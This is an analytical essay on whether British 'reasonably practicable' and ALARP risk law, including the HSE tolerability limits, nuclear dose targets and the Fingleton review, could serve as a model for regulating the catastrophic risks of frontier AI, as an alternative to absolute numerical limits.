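# Reasonable practicability and gross disproportion as alternatives to absolute limits on AI risk

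## What the British duty requires and why it is proposed for AI

Reasonable practicability is the standard in British health and safety law for how far an employer, a mine owner or a nuclear operator must go to protect people from the risks of its work. Whoever creates the risk (regulators say "the dutyholder") must keep reducing it until the next measure would take far more money, time and trouble than the reduction justifies. The law sets no single level of risk that counts as safe enough.

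A government that wants to control the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, could copy the British approach or set an absolute limit, which is more familiar. An absolute limit is a stated level of risk, say a one-in-a-million chance per year of some catastrophe, that no developer may exceed, whatever it costs to stay below it. Under the British approach, each developer would instead have to keep reducing risk until doing more became unreasonable. A limit is easier to state and gives developers a definite target. But someone has to choose the figure, and someone has to find out whether a given model meets it, which is hard for a technology with a short accident record and disputed benefits and dangers. The British duty appeals mostly because it seems to need no such figure.

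### Two scales in a coal mine

The usual reading of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. According to the encyclopedia article *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of material fell from its side and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to hold it. It contained a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the surrounding rock, in this case a fossilised tree.

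The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, unless the owner could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that the roadway had looked strong and showed no sign of a hidden defect. It added that if this road needed lining, so did every road in every mine, and that lining them all would be unreasonably expensive.

Lord Justice Asquith's answer became the standard definition. He held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. If the owner can show a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice, the owner may leave out the safety measure. Lawyers later disputed how much weight to give the word "gross". Asquith also held that the owner must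 make this comparison before the accident.

The Board had no calculation to present. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a short case note, explains that the Board's officials had never considered whether they could support this roadway, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support. The Board lost because of this failure, not because anyone compared the price of props with the chance of a fall and found the props cheap. The court that introduced the test of weighing risk against cost into British law therefore seems hardly to have needed it.

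The Board's argument about cost had some merit, though. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, finds in the English cases the idea that a precaution due in one case is due in all similar cases, so a court should consider the aggregate cost. The Board's mistake was to treat all its roads as similar when only some of them needed support. An AI developer could similarly argue that a costly test of one model would commit it to testing every model it trains. On the reasoning in *Edwards*, the reply is to ask which models need the test.

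### The duty in the 1974 Act

Parliament extended the phrase to all workplaces in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2(1) requires employers to protect their employees' health, safety and welfare at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Lawyers and regulators abbreviate the qualification to SFAIRP. Section 3(1) gives employers the same qualified duty towards anyone else their business may expose to risk. This duty is the closest in the Act to an AI developer's situation, because most of the people its product could hurt are not its employees.

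Section 6 extends the duty to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. Designers and manufacturers must also do any research needed to discover the risks their product creates and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them. None of these sections mentions AI. Whether a court would apply them to harm caused by a model's answers is a question for lawyers, but the case for borrowing the test does not depend on it, because Parliament could write the same words into a new statute.

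The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites, tells its inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* that dutyholders have to assess only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within their control or influence. The duty can apply before any accident has happened, because a foreseeable possibility of harm is enough. The foreseeability condition could matter a great deal for AI, where some of the feared catastrophes have no precedent and informed people disagree about whether they could happen. A developer who persuaded a court that such an event was not reasonably foreseeable would not have to weigh the risk against the burden of reducing it.

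ONR also disregards whether a dutyholder can afford a measure, and holds dutyholders of every size to the same standard. The sacrifice in Asquith's test is the cost of the measure, regardless of the owner's wealth. Under the same approach, a small AI company could not justify weaker safeguards by arguing that a larger rival has a bigger budget.

Under Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a defendant prosecuted for failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This departs from the ordinary rule that the prosecution proves its case. Within months, as Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975) records, a member of Parliament asked the government to move the burden back to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants "will already have considered as part of their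 statutory duty" what means they had of protecting people. This follows Asquith's reasoning, under which failing to make the calculation in advance is already a breach of duty, and a dutyholder who did make it can produce it.

When experts dispute a risk, this allocation of the burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the test, because the defendant loses if neither side can establish whether a further safeguard was worth its cost. A legislature could get the same advantage from an absolute limit on AI risk by requiring the developer to prove that its model stays below the limit.

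SFAIRP is closely related to ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, explains that the Act and regulations usually use SFAIRP, while risk specialists use ALARP. ONR gives the two a similar meaning and uses ALARP for everyday purposes. The simplest way to distinguish them is that a dutyholder acts so far as is reasonably practicable, and the risk that remains is then as low as reasonably practicable. The practical guidance may change, because HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 and had only minor updates in 2003.

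### The European challenge

The British wording has faced one serious challenge in court. In 1989 the European Community adopted Directive 89/391, a framework directive on safety at work. Article 5(1) requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work" and does not mention practicability. A recital adds that safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". The European Commission first complained to the British government in 1997 and sued in 2005. It argued that SFAIRP let employers escape responsibility by showing that a measure would have been grossly disproportionate in money, time or trouble.

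The dispute in the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) was about no-fault liability, a narrower question than whether an employer's duty should be absolute or relative. The Commission conceded that the directive does not demand a workplace free of risk, and accepted that an employer might find some risks so small that they called for no preventive measures. But it wanted the employer to be liable for any accident that followed, even if he was not at fault, with a narrow exception for unforeseeable or exceptional events.

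The court dismissed the action on 14 June 2007. It held that Article 5(1) states a general duty of safety and does not specify any form of liability. The Commission had pointed out that Britain and Ireland once asked for SFAIRP to be included in the directive and were refused. The court drew no conclusion from this, because the request was meant to solve a problem for common-law countries, whose courts must read statutes literally and would have had trouble with a duty in absolute terms. The Commission also complained that SFAIRP narrowed the duty itself. The court found that the Commission, which bore the burden of proof, had never made clear what the duty required apart from liability after an accident, and so had not shown that the British version fell short.

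So the court never ruled on whether cost may limit safety. Both sides reported a broader ruling. HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) announced that the court had upheld a key element of British law. ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (2007), a notice from the research institute of the European trade unions, said the court had accepted that financial considerations can limit the employer's duty. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, was more accurate in complaining of the judgment's "Delphic obscurity".

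In its announcement, HSE also cited Great Britain's rate of 1.1 workplace deaths per 100,000 workers in 2003, against a European average of 2.5. These figures are some evidence that a qualified duty can coexist with good safety, but they do not separate the effect of the duty's wording from the effects of inspection or the mix of industries. HSE advised care with such comparisons.

Two points from the case bear on AI. The first is HSE's remark that some other European countries write their safety law in absolute terms and leave the courts to apply it flexibly and proportionately. An absolute limit on AI risk could likewise become relative in practice, without the weighing being made explicit. The second is that SFAIRP determines how much a dutyholder must do to reduce risk, but not who bears the loss if an accident still happens. The British government told the court that social security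 and ordinary civil claims provide for victims of workplace accidents. Neither can be assumed to cope with a very large AI accident.

### Absolute, relative and process-based criteria

A criterion of acceptable risk is absolute when it compares the risk with a fixed level. For example, a driver who exceeds a motorway speed limit breaks the law no matter how good the car's brakes are or how urgent the journey is.

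A relative criterion compares the risk with something else in the situation, such as the cost of reducing it or the danger of the alternative. Parents apply one when they put a safety catch on the medicine cupboard but not on the sock drawer. They can make that choice without stating an acceptable rate of childhood injury.

A process-based criterion is met when the responsible people take the required steps, whatever the level of risk. For example, a café meets such a rule if its staff check and record the fridge temperature every day.

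British law uses all three. HSE (2013) notes that some safety regulations impose a strict duty, and that having done what was reasonably practicable is no defence to breaching it. ONR contrasts goal-based duties such as SFAIRP with prescriptive ones, which may set a number, such as a radiation dose limit, or require a step, such as consulting a named party. The 1974 Act itself requires employers to prepare a written safety policy and bring it to their employees' notice. Even *Edwards*, the leading authority for the relative test, was decided on a procedural omission. Someone can therefore favour the British duty for AI without opposing numerical limits or compulsory procedures. The more specific claim to examine is that the relative test, where it applies, can determine what is required without a number set from outside.

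### The argument that a relative test needs no anchor

An AI regulator setting a risk limit would naturally look for a figure from another field to base it on, such as the risk limit for nuclear plants or the sum that a transport ministry assigns to preventing one death. If one regulator tolerates a risk that another forbids, and one department will spend many times what another will to save a life, then no figure would be better justified than the others, and the AI regulator's limit would depend on where it happened to look.

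The relative test appears to avoid this problem. ONR summarises it in two questions: what more could the dutyholder do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it? Neither question refers to an acceptable level of risk. ONR describes the test as primarily qualitative and treats cost-benefit analysis as useful support for the argument. On this view, a regulator could hold AI developers to a demanding standard without first settling how much risk from AI society should accept.

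The difficulty with Asquith's test is that it weighs risk against money, time and trouble, which are measured in different units. Suppose a measure costs £10,000 and removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of a single death. Dividing the cost by the chance gives £1 million per death prevented. Even if the regulator never states a figure, its decision on the measure implies a value for preventing a death, multiplied by whatever allowance it makes for gross disproportion. The result of that multiplication is below £1 million if the regulator lets the dutyholder refuse the measure, and £1 million or more if it insists on the measure.

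English judges have long left the figure unstated. Gilles found that the first decisions to balance cost against risk openly and at length were these "reasonably practicable" cases of the 1930s and 1940s, and that judges still do it "intuitively, qualitatively, verbally, impressionistically". In a typical judgment, as he describes it, the judge observes that the risk was small but the possible injury grave, and that the precaution would have been expensive but not exorbitant, so the employer should have taken it. A judgment for the employer reads almost the same, apart from its conclusion and a few adjectives. Gilles accepts that this could be called either discretion or arbitrariness.

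A defender of the test can reply that in most decisions either the risk or the cost clearly outweighs the other. When a cheap measure removes a large risk, any reasonable value of life gives the same answer, so it doesn't matter that the value is left unstated. This is a good reply for factories and mines, where a judge can draw on ordinary experience of how often people slip and what a handrail costs. It is weaker for frontier AI, because estimates of the risk may differ so widely that one expert finds a measure well worth its cost while another finds the cost grossly disproportionate, and courts have no record of earlier accidents to guide their judgment.

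Whether the test can do without borrowed numbers has to be settled step by step, because a figure could enter at any of five points:

1. **Check the limits.** British regulators sort risks into unacceptable, tolerable if ALARP, and broadly acceptable, and somebody has to say where the boundaries lie.
2. **List the measures.** The dutyholder sets out what more it could do and compares its safeguards with relevant good practice, the established measures that a regulator accepts as a starting point.
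3. **Value the risk removed and count the cost.** Each measure needs an estimate of the harm it would prevent, some way of setting that harm against money, and an account of the sacrifice.
4. **Apply the factor.** Since cost must exceed benefit by a gross margin before the dutyholder may refuse a measure, someone has to decide how large that margin is.
5. **Have the result judged.** The regulator, and in the last resort a court, decides whether the dutyholder has done enough.

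## Checking the risk against upper and lower limits

The duty to do what is reasonably practicable contains no figure, but British regulators apply it alongside an upper and a lower limit on risk. They will not normally allow a risk above the upper limit, and they stop asking for improvements below the lower one. Cost is weighed against risk between the two. These limits, which date back to a public inquiry into one power station, matter to anyone who wants to adopt the duty for AI because it avoids numbers.

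### From Sizewell B to a general framework

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in his 1986 report that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk from such stations. HSE also licensed nuclear sites at the time. Layfield wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion, but thought people had too little information to form an opinion. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). A second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, examined the document closely, and HSE revised it in 1992.

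HSE distinguishes a "tolerable" risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they take it more or less as it is. A family living below a dam, for example, may tolerate the risk for years while still wanting it reduced.

HSE then set out three tests. A regulator asks whether the risk is so great, or the outcome so unacceptable, that it must refuse the activity altogether. It also asks whether the risk is already so small that no further precaution is necessary. If the answer to both is no, the dutyholder must reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and Asquith's weighing determines how low that is.

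HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended this tolerability of risk framework from nuclear power to every hazard HSE regulates. HSE wrote it to explain its own decisions, and warned dutyholders that if they copied the method, they would be using it in a different context. It proposed numbers for only a few categories of risk, such as the risk of death.

### The figures and where they came from

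The table gives the upper and lower limits that HSE set for individual workers and members of the public, and those that ONR now states for the worst nuclear accidents. All are chances per year.

| Who could die | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| An individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| An individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
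| 100 or more people, from accidents at one nuclear site | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

HSE justified the individual figures by comparing them with risks that people already ran. The limit for workers, one in 1,000 a year, was about the risk of death for high-risk groups in relatively dangerous industries such as mining, so it allows a job to be about as dangerous as the riskiest ordinary jobs of the 1980s. The limit for the public, one in 10,000, is close to the average risk of dying on the roads. HSE counted more than 5,000 traffic deaths a year, which is about one in 11,000 for a population of some 57 million.

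The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers because workers are paid and have some choice about the job, while people who live near a plant may have neither compensation nor choice. HSE observed that people want the risks others impose on them to be much lower than the risks they choose to take. The lower limit, one in a million, was roughly the chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home, which most people ignore. HSE compared it to the chance of picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar.

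Accidents that kill many people at once needed a separate limit. In 2001 HSE treated an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance was above one in 5,000 a year. It based this figure on the risk that oil and chemical installations posed to residents of Canvey Island on the Thames, which officials had studied and society had in effect tolerated. The nuclear limit, which applies to accidents that kill 100 or more, is twenty times stricter. ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) explains that such accidents can do harm over long distances and many years, with regional or national consequences. ONR counts eventual deaths from radiation as well as immediate ones.

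So numbers enter at the first step of the judgement, as numeric anchors that HSE took from mines, roads and gas boilers. The fact that miners ran a risk of one in 1,000 doesn't show that they should have. But HSE had a better defence than habit, because comparing an unfamiliar risk with familiar ones gave people without technical training a basis for argument, which Layfield had asked for. HSE also cautioned that other industries need not have precisely the same limits as nuclear power, since some hazards are more readily acceptable than others, so an AI regulator that copied the table would be ignoring HSE's advice.

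### Which of these numbers are law

Parliament enacted the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, but not the lines in the table. The absolute numerical limits in this area are on radiation dose, measured in millisieverts (mSv). Under the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017, no worker may normally receive more than 20 mSv a year from work with radiation, and no member of the public more than 1 mSv.

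ONR's upper limits, which it calls basic safety levels, are mostly policy. Two restate the legal dose limits, and the rest are guidance to inspectors on what ONR expects. ONR states that its risk framework has no legal status and is not enough by itself to justify demanding a particular action. It expects a new plant to meet the levels. An older plant that fails one may keep running if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk. If the operator doesn't meet both conditions, ONR considers shutting the plant down.

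This makes the upper limit less strict than HSE's wording suggests. HSE wrote in 2001 that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits. In practice, ONR may tolerate an "unacceptable" risk for a while, under close watch, because shutting an ageing plant may be difficult or bring risks of its own. ONR can allow this because it keeps the power to close the plant later. A regulator has no such power over an AI model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone may have kept a copy.

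The lower limit isn't absolute either. A dutyholder whose risk falls below it still has a legal duty to do more if more is reasonably practicable, but ONR won't spend its inspectors' time on risks that low.

### From one in a million to 0.02 millisieverts

A figure for the risk of death is no use to an inspector with a radiation meter, so regulators converted it into a dose. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, sets out the derivation. It needs two inputs:

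- The broadly acceptable risk of death for a member of the public is one in a million a year.
- Each sievert of radiation raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by 5%, or 0.05.

Dividing 0.000001 by 0.05 gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv a year. ONR adopted this as its "basic safety objective" for anyone outside a nuclear site during normal operation.

The 5% comes from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose, however small, adds risk in proportion to its size. Scientists dispute this at low doses, where any effect is too small to observe directly. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose system most countries follow, keeps the model but acknowledges the uncertainty, and it cautions against predicting deaths by adding up tiny doses across large populations.

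By the same arithmetic, a worker who received the full legal limit of 20 mSv each year would run an added risk of one in 1,000 for each year's dose, which is HSE's upper line for workers. The public limit of 1 mSv gives a risk of one in 20,000, which is half HSE's upper line for the public and fifty times the level that HSE called broadly acceptable.

### The complaint that targets became requirements

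In February 2025 the British government announced a taskforce to speed up nuclear projects and cut their cost without compromising safety. The economist John Fingleton led it and published his final report that November, with 47 recommendations. He regarded the 0.02 mSv figure as a clear case of over-regulation.

Fingleton supports his case partly by comparing the objective with doses people already receive. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, which is 135 times the annual objective. A single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv, four times the annual objective. These comparisons give his case limited support. On the 5% assumption, the average dose carries a yearly risk of about one in 7,400, which HSE would have called unacceptable if a factory had imposed it on its neighbours. The framework also governs the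 radiation that somebody else adds, not the background radiation that people cannot avoid. Fingleton's example of Cornwall, where radon gas raises the average to 8.3 mSv, is more helpful to him because people choose to live there, though probably few of them have looked up the dose.

Fingleton also complains that operators and inspectors came to treat the objectives as targets to hit. Defenders of the objectives say that they only tell inspectors when to stop, but ONR's principles also described them as reflecting modern standards and expectations. The regulators lowered dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, and ONR acknowledges that the reduction did not reflect any significant change in risk estimates. One can defend the reduction on ALARP grounds, since doses that most of the industry already achieves are probably practicable for the rest. But it also means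 that regulators tighten the standard when the industry performs well, even if nobody has found the old standard unsafe.

It is difficult to judge how far the hardening went, because Fingleton chose not to reference the consultation responses and the evidence behind his case studies, so that people would speak openly. One case is an expensive change to a reactor's ventilation that reduced emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the public limit, then under the 5% assumption the change lowered the most exposed person's risk by one in 200 million a year. In another case, however, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for a more proportionate treatment of earthquake risk at a new facility, and saved about £94 million and nine months. An operator could evidently win such an argument, which suggests that operators' timidity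 was part of the problem.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, in an October 2026 policy brief republished as nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), object that the Fingleton Review calls current practice overly cautious without evidence that readers can readily check. They add that nuclear risks the industry first denied have tended to come to light later. Their objection about evidence is right for the Review's case studies, but anyone can check the derivation of 0.02 mSv with a calculator and judge whether one in a million belongs in it.

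### Who should draw the lines

Fingleton thought ministers should decide where the limits fall, because that depends on how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear power. He argued that regulators had filled a gap left by government. He recommended that government define the tolerability of risk for the nuclear sector and direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. The regulators would then revise their numerical targets to match. He also wanted to drop "grossly" from the legal test.

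HSE similarly wrote in 1992 that final judgements about tolerability are not for experts alone. But Fingleton would give the decision to a government that is also committed to building the plants. *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?*, a legal commentary from barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, warns that treating caution as inefficiency shifts the baseline against which regulators judge proportionality. It adds that regulators such as ONR work at arm's length from ministers to protect safety decisions from political and economic pressure.

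Ministers took a middle course in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's formal response of 13 March. They agreed that 0.02 mSv was overly conservative and promised an independent expert panel to define the framework's terms for the nuclear sector by June, but they kept the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and the framework itself. In criticising the target, they complained of safety upgrades with "no health benefits", which fits poorly with keeping the linear model, because under that model every reduction in dose has some benefit. They could more consistently have said that the benefit was too small to be worth the money, which is an ordinary ALARP argument.

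The panel's June deadline passed without ONR receiving its findings. ONR (2026) consulted on new Safety Assessment Principles from 27 July to 18 September, and said it would update its risk framework once the panel had reported. ONR (2025) had begun revising the principles in September 2025, before Fingleton's final report, but *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (ONR, 2026) presented the consultation as progress on ONR's response to him.

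The draft renames "numerical targets" as "risk indicators" and "basic safety objectives" as "regulatory focus levels", which ONR says are not targets for dutyholders. Inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets these levels, provided the estimate of risk is credible. For people off site in normal operation, the level rises from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. For employees on site who do not work with radiation, it rises from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. In the analysis of design faults, the level for a person off site rises from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv. ONR plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

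ONR explains the new off-site figure by the doses likely around existing and modern plants and by how accurately those doses can be measured. Under the old conversion from dose to risk, 0.1 mSv means a risk of one in 200,000 a year, five times the level HSE called broadly acceptable. Yet the draft still puts the boundary of the broadly acceptable region at one in a million and equates that boundary with the new focus level. A dose of 0.1 mSv can match that risk only if a millisievert is less dangerous than the linear model assumes. The new figure may be more sensible than the old one, which had a derivation that critics could attack, but it rests more on what is practical and less on a stated risk of death.

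### Risk thresholds for AI

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes doing for AI roughly what Layfield asked HSE to do for nuclear power. A risk threshold, as the paper uses the term, defines how much risk is too much. For example, a threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a scheme can combine an upper limit with ALARP beneath it, as in British practice.

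They recommend that companies base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, and use risk thresholds to help set them. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for risk thresholds to decide releases directly. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the underlying level of risk.

Here, as in the derivation of 0.02 mSv, somebody chooses a tolerable risk, then converts it into a quantity that a tester can measure. Nuclear regulators could make the conversion because they had the figure of 5% per sievert. That figure came largely from decades of research on survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, and even it is disputed at low doses. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many deaths to expect from a given improvement in a model's ability to plan a cyberattack. Without one, a company that announces both a risk threshold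 and a capability threshold cannot show that the second follows from the first.

A regulator would also have to decide what the limit applies to. ONR's limit on accidents killing 100 or more applies to each site, and Britain has few nuclear sites. If an AI limit applied to each model, ten developers with ten models each could all comply while the total risk reached a hundred times the limit. A limit on the whole industry would avoid this, but someone would have to divide it among developers.

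In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* of May 2024, sixteen companies publicly promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They accepted the idea of an upper limit, but each company could decide where to set its own.

### When the worst outcome is the death of everyone

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill all of humanity, and HSE's limits on individual risk give odd results for such an event. If everyone dies, each person's risk equals the probability of the event. A yearly probability of one in 10,000 would equal the upper limit for the public, but in a population of 8 billion it amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths a year. At one in a million, the broadly acceptable level, the average is still 8,000.

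The figures for large accidents don't help much either, because they put all accidents with 100 or more deaths in one category. One could extend them by keeping the average number of deaths per year constant. A one-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing 100 people averages one death in a thousand years. For the extinction of 8 billion people to have the same average, its yearly probability would have to be about one in 8 trillion. This counts only the living, not the loss of all future generations. No test or record of experience could show that a risk is that small, so a developer with the burden of proof could never meet the limit. If a legislature decides that this is the right result, it should enact an explicit ban.

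Dropping the upper limit would avoid these difficulties, but the relative duty alone could permit a very high risk. The duty is demanding when the stakes are so high and there are still safeguards to adopt. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of extinction by only one in a million saves 8,000 lives a year on average, and few costs would be grossly disproportionate to that. But suppose a developer has adopted every known measure and the remaining chance of catastrophe is one in 200. Nothing further is practicable, so the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and a duty with no upper limit requires nothing more of the developer.

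A defender of the duty can answer that not releasing the model, or not training it, is a measure that is always available. Taking that measure would mean losing everything useful the model would have done. A regulator could weigh this loss too, and might well forbid the model without having stated any limit. It is uncertain whether British practice supports doing so. Fingleton notes that ALARP does not explicitly include an activity's wider benefits to society, although regulators have sometimes used the word "trouble" to decide whether a nuclear plant should keep operating. The answer would also depend on how much good the model was expected to do, and developers know the most about this but also have the strongest interest in the answer. With an upper limit, the regulator would not have to settle that question. But the limit would also forbid a model whose benefits did justify the danger,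 for example by preventing a worse catastrophe, so people who expect such benefits from AI have reason to object.

The upper limit need not be a single probability. HSE's first test allows a regulator to refuse an activity because the risk is too great or because the outcome is unacceptable. ONR's draft principles develop this test further for large or early releases of radioactive material. The operator should show that it has "practically eliminated" every sequence of events that could lead to such a release, either because the sequence is physically impossible or because the design makes it extremely unlikely with a high degree of confidence. The principles are guidance, and ONR accepts that the full demonstration may be disproportionate for some facilities.

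Applied to AI, a requirement of this kind would focus on whether a developer understands how its model could cause a catastrophe and has independent barriers to prevent one. Someone would still have to decide how unlikely "extremely unlikely" is, which could reintroduce a numerical limit. But the demand for confidence would matter even before anyone settled the number, because a developer that could not say whether the chance was one in a hundred or one in a billion would fail the requirement regardless of how many safeguards it had.

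## Listing the measures and comparing them with good practice

A dutyholder whose risk lies between the two limits must first list what else it could do to reduce that risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, required operators to go through their risks systematically and write down measures that might reduce them. HSE thought operators would rarely find that they could do nothing more short of shutting the plant. It also commissioned a database of possible measures, which helped inspectors judge whether an operator could do more.

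Listing the measures takes no calculation, and often neither does the rest of the judgement. HSE tells its staff that they can decide "the great majority of cases" by comparing a dutyholder's measures with existing good practice. The dutyholder first adopts the measures that good practice requires. It then considers what else would reduce the risk, and does that too unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

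### What makes a practice good and relevant

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as a standard for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a dutyholder applies it properly to a relevant case. Common use in a trade is therefore not enough to make a practice good. Approved Codes of Practice carry the most legal weight. If a prosecutor proves that a firm did not follow one, the court will find the firm at fault unless the firm shows that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE also recognises its own guidance, British and international standards, and guidance from trade bodies. An unwritten custom can also qualify if it is well defined and a whole sector follows it.

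Before HSE recognises a standard, it checks that the standard takes account of the risk, the cost of the controls and whether they are technically feasible. It prefers standards that remove a hazard or contain it by engineering to ones that depend on procedures and protective equipment, so it would favour a saw that stops when its guard opens over a sign telling workers to keep their hands clear. The standard must also define the circumstances it covers, which determine whether it is relevant. Good rules for storing petrol at a filling station may be of little use at a refinery.

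Regulators have practical reasons for making good practice the baseline. HSE's guidance on hazardous installations, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, does not require dutyholders to consider risk, cost and feasibility explicitly where good practice fully meets the ALARP standard, because somebody will already have considered them. A small firm can then comply without hiring a risk analyst. The baseline also helps prevent operators from using favourable risk estimates to justify doing less. HSE expected chemical operators to follow authoritative good practice whatever their own risk estimates showed, and it accepts a different method only if the resulting risk is no greater. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), principles drawn up with the nuclear industry and its regulators, also allows nuclear operators to base their argument on good practice alone if the practice is genuinely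 relevant.

A dutyholder that follows good practice can therefore skip weighing cost against risk because other people did it earlier, perhaps decades earlier. If they rejected an expensive control in favour of a cheaper and weaker one, their choice implied a value for the lives at stake, just as a judge's decision does. Usually the choice will have been easy, and long use in many workplaces will have shown whether the control works. A young industry has neither easy choices nor long experience with its controls.

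Good practice may not be enough where a single accident could kill many people. According to HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, the designers of a complex facility must consider its risks as a whole, because joining systems can create dangers that none of them has alone. Even for these facilities, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments about the probability of failure.

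### The case for showing ALARP without prediction

Some engineers would go further and not use probabilities for rare accidents at all. In *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, a paper for a chemical engineers' conference that gives his personal views, Miller (2019) distinguishes statistics from prediction. Statistics need a large, representative sample, such as a country's road accidents. No such sample exists for explosions at a particular kind of chemical plant, so analysts use other data, such as records of small leaks, which have different causes from the large leaks that lead to disasters. They then multiply probabilities as if the failures were independent. Miller cites a controlled study in which consultants' predictions varied by a factor of 10,000.

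He proposes a "Well-Reasoned Argument" in place of prediction. The dutyholder identifies every foreseeable hazard and traces how it could lead to harm. It shows that its barriers work in each scenario and do not share a weakness. It complies with good practice and adopts every further measure unless the cost is greatly disproportionate, judged by reason or society's expectations.

An explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, illustrates the difference. A pump had stopped, and when operators restarted it, the change in temperature fractured a cold, brittle vessel and two people died. A conventional analysis might have used an average rate of human error. Miller would instead have had someone examine what happens when that pump stops and restarts. This could have led to an automatic shutdown or a steel that does not turn brittle, without anyone needing to know how often operators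 make mistakes.

This is the best case for a duty without numbers, and British law readily allows such a duty. Miller points out that only the offshore regulations ever required operators to quantify risk, and that the government removed the requirement in 2005. Fingleton reports that the large majority of ALARP assessments in the nuclear industry rest on qualitative arguments. Miller's method also directs attention to causes that somebody can fix, and a regulator can follow the reasoning without trusting a computer model.

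However, Miller still relies on likelihood when he decides what is foreseeable. He imagines a gas explosion that requires a large pipe to rupture, the wind to blow in an unusual way and the shutdown system to fail at the same moment. The pipe has little potential for failure and the three conditions are independent, so he concludes that the combination is not reasonably foreseeable. But he is multiplying small probabilities, using words instead of numbers. If pipes of that size burst every few years, he would have to conclude otherwise. His defence would be that a reader can dispute each reason separately, which is harder with a figure from a model. That is a good defence for pipes and wind, because engineers know roughly how they behave.

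Close decisions about cost are also hard to make without figures. Miller is no doubt right that a court would easily see that burying a nuclear power station deep enough to make it safe was disproportionate. But he also discusses the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove, which killed 31 people after an analysis had put the cost of automatic train protection at 3.1 times its benefit. He objects that the system, at £8.9 million, needed to save only 3.6 lives to justify its cost. He divides the cost by an official value of £2.45 million per life to get this figure, so his own argument uses a number from outside the case.

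Miller also has a mathematical objection to cost-benefit analysis when the risk is very uncertain. Someone who is unsure of a probability should use the average of the possible values, and if these differ by orders of magnitude, the highest one largely determines the average. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of an accident is equally likely to be one in 100, one in 10,000 or one in a million. The average is about one in 300, more than thirty times the middle estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the most pessimistic value. Miller infers that the calculation would make every safety measure mandatory, but the average can never exceed the worst estimate, so some measures would still cost too much. The objection shows, however, that a dutyholder who calculates with a single best guess may greatly understate the benefit of a precaution.

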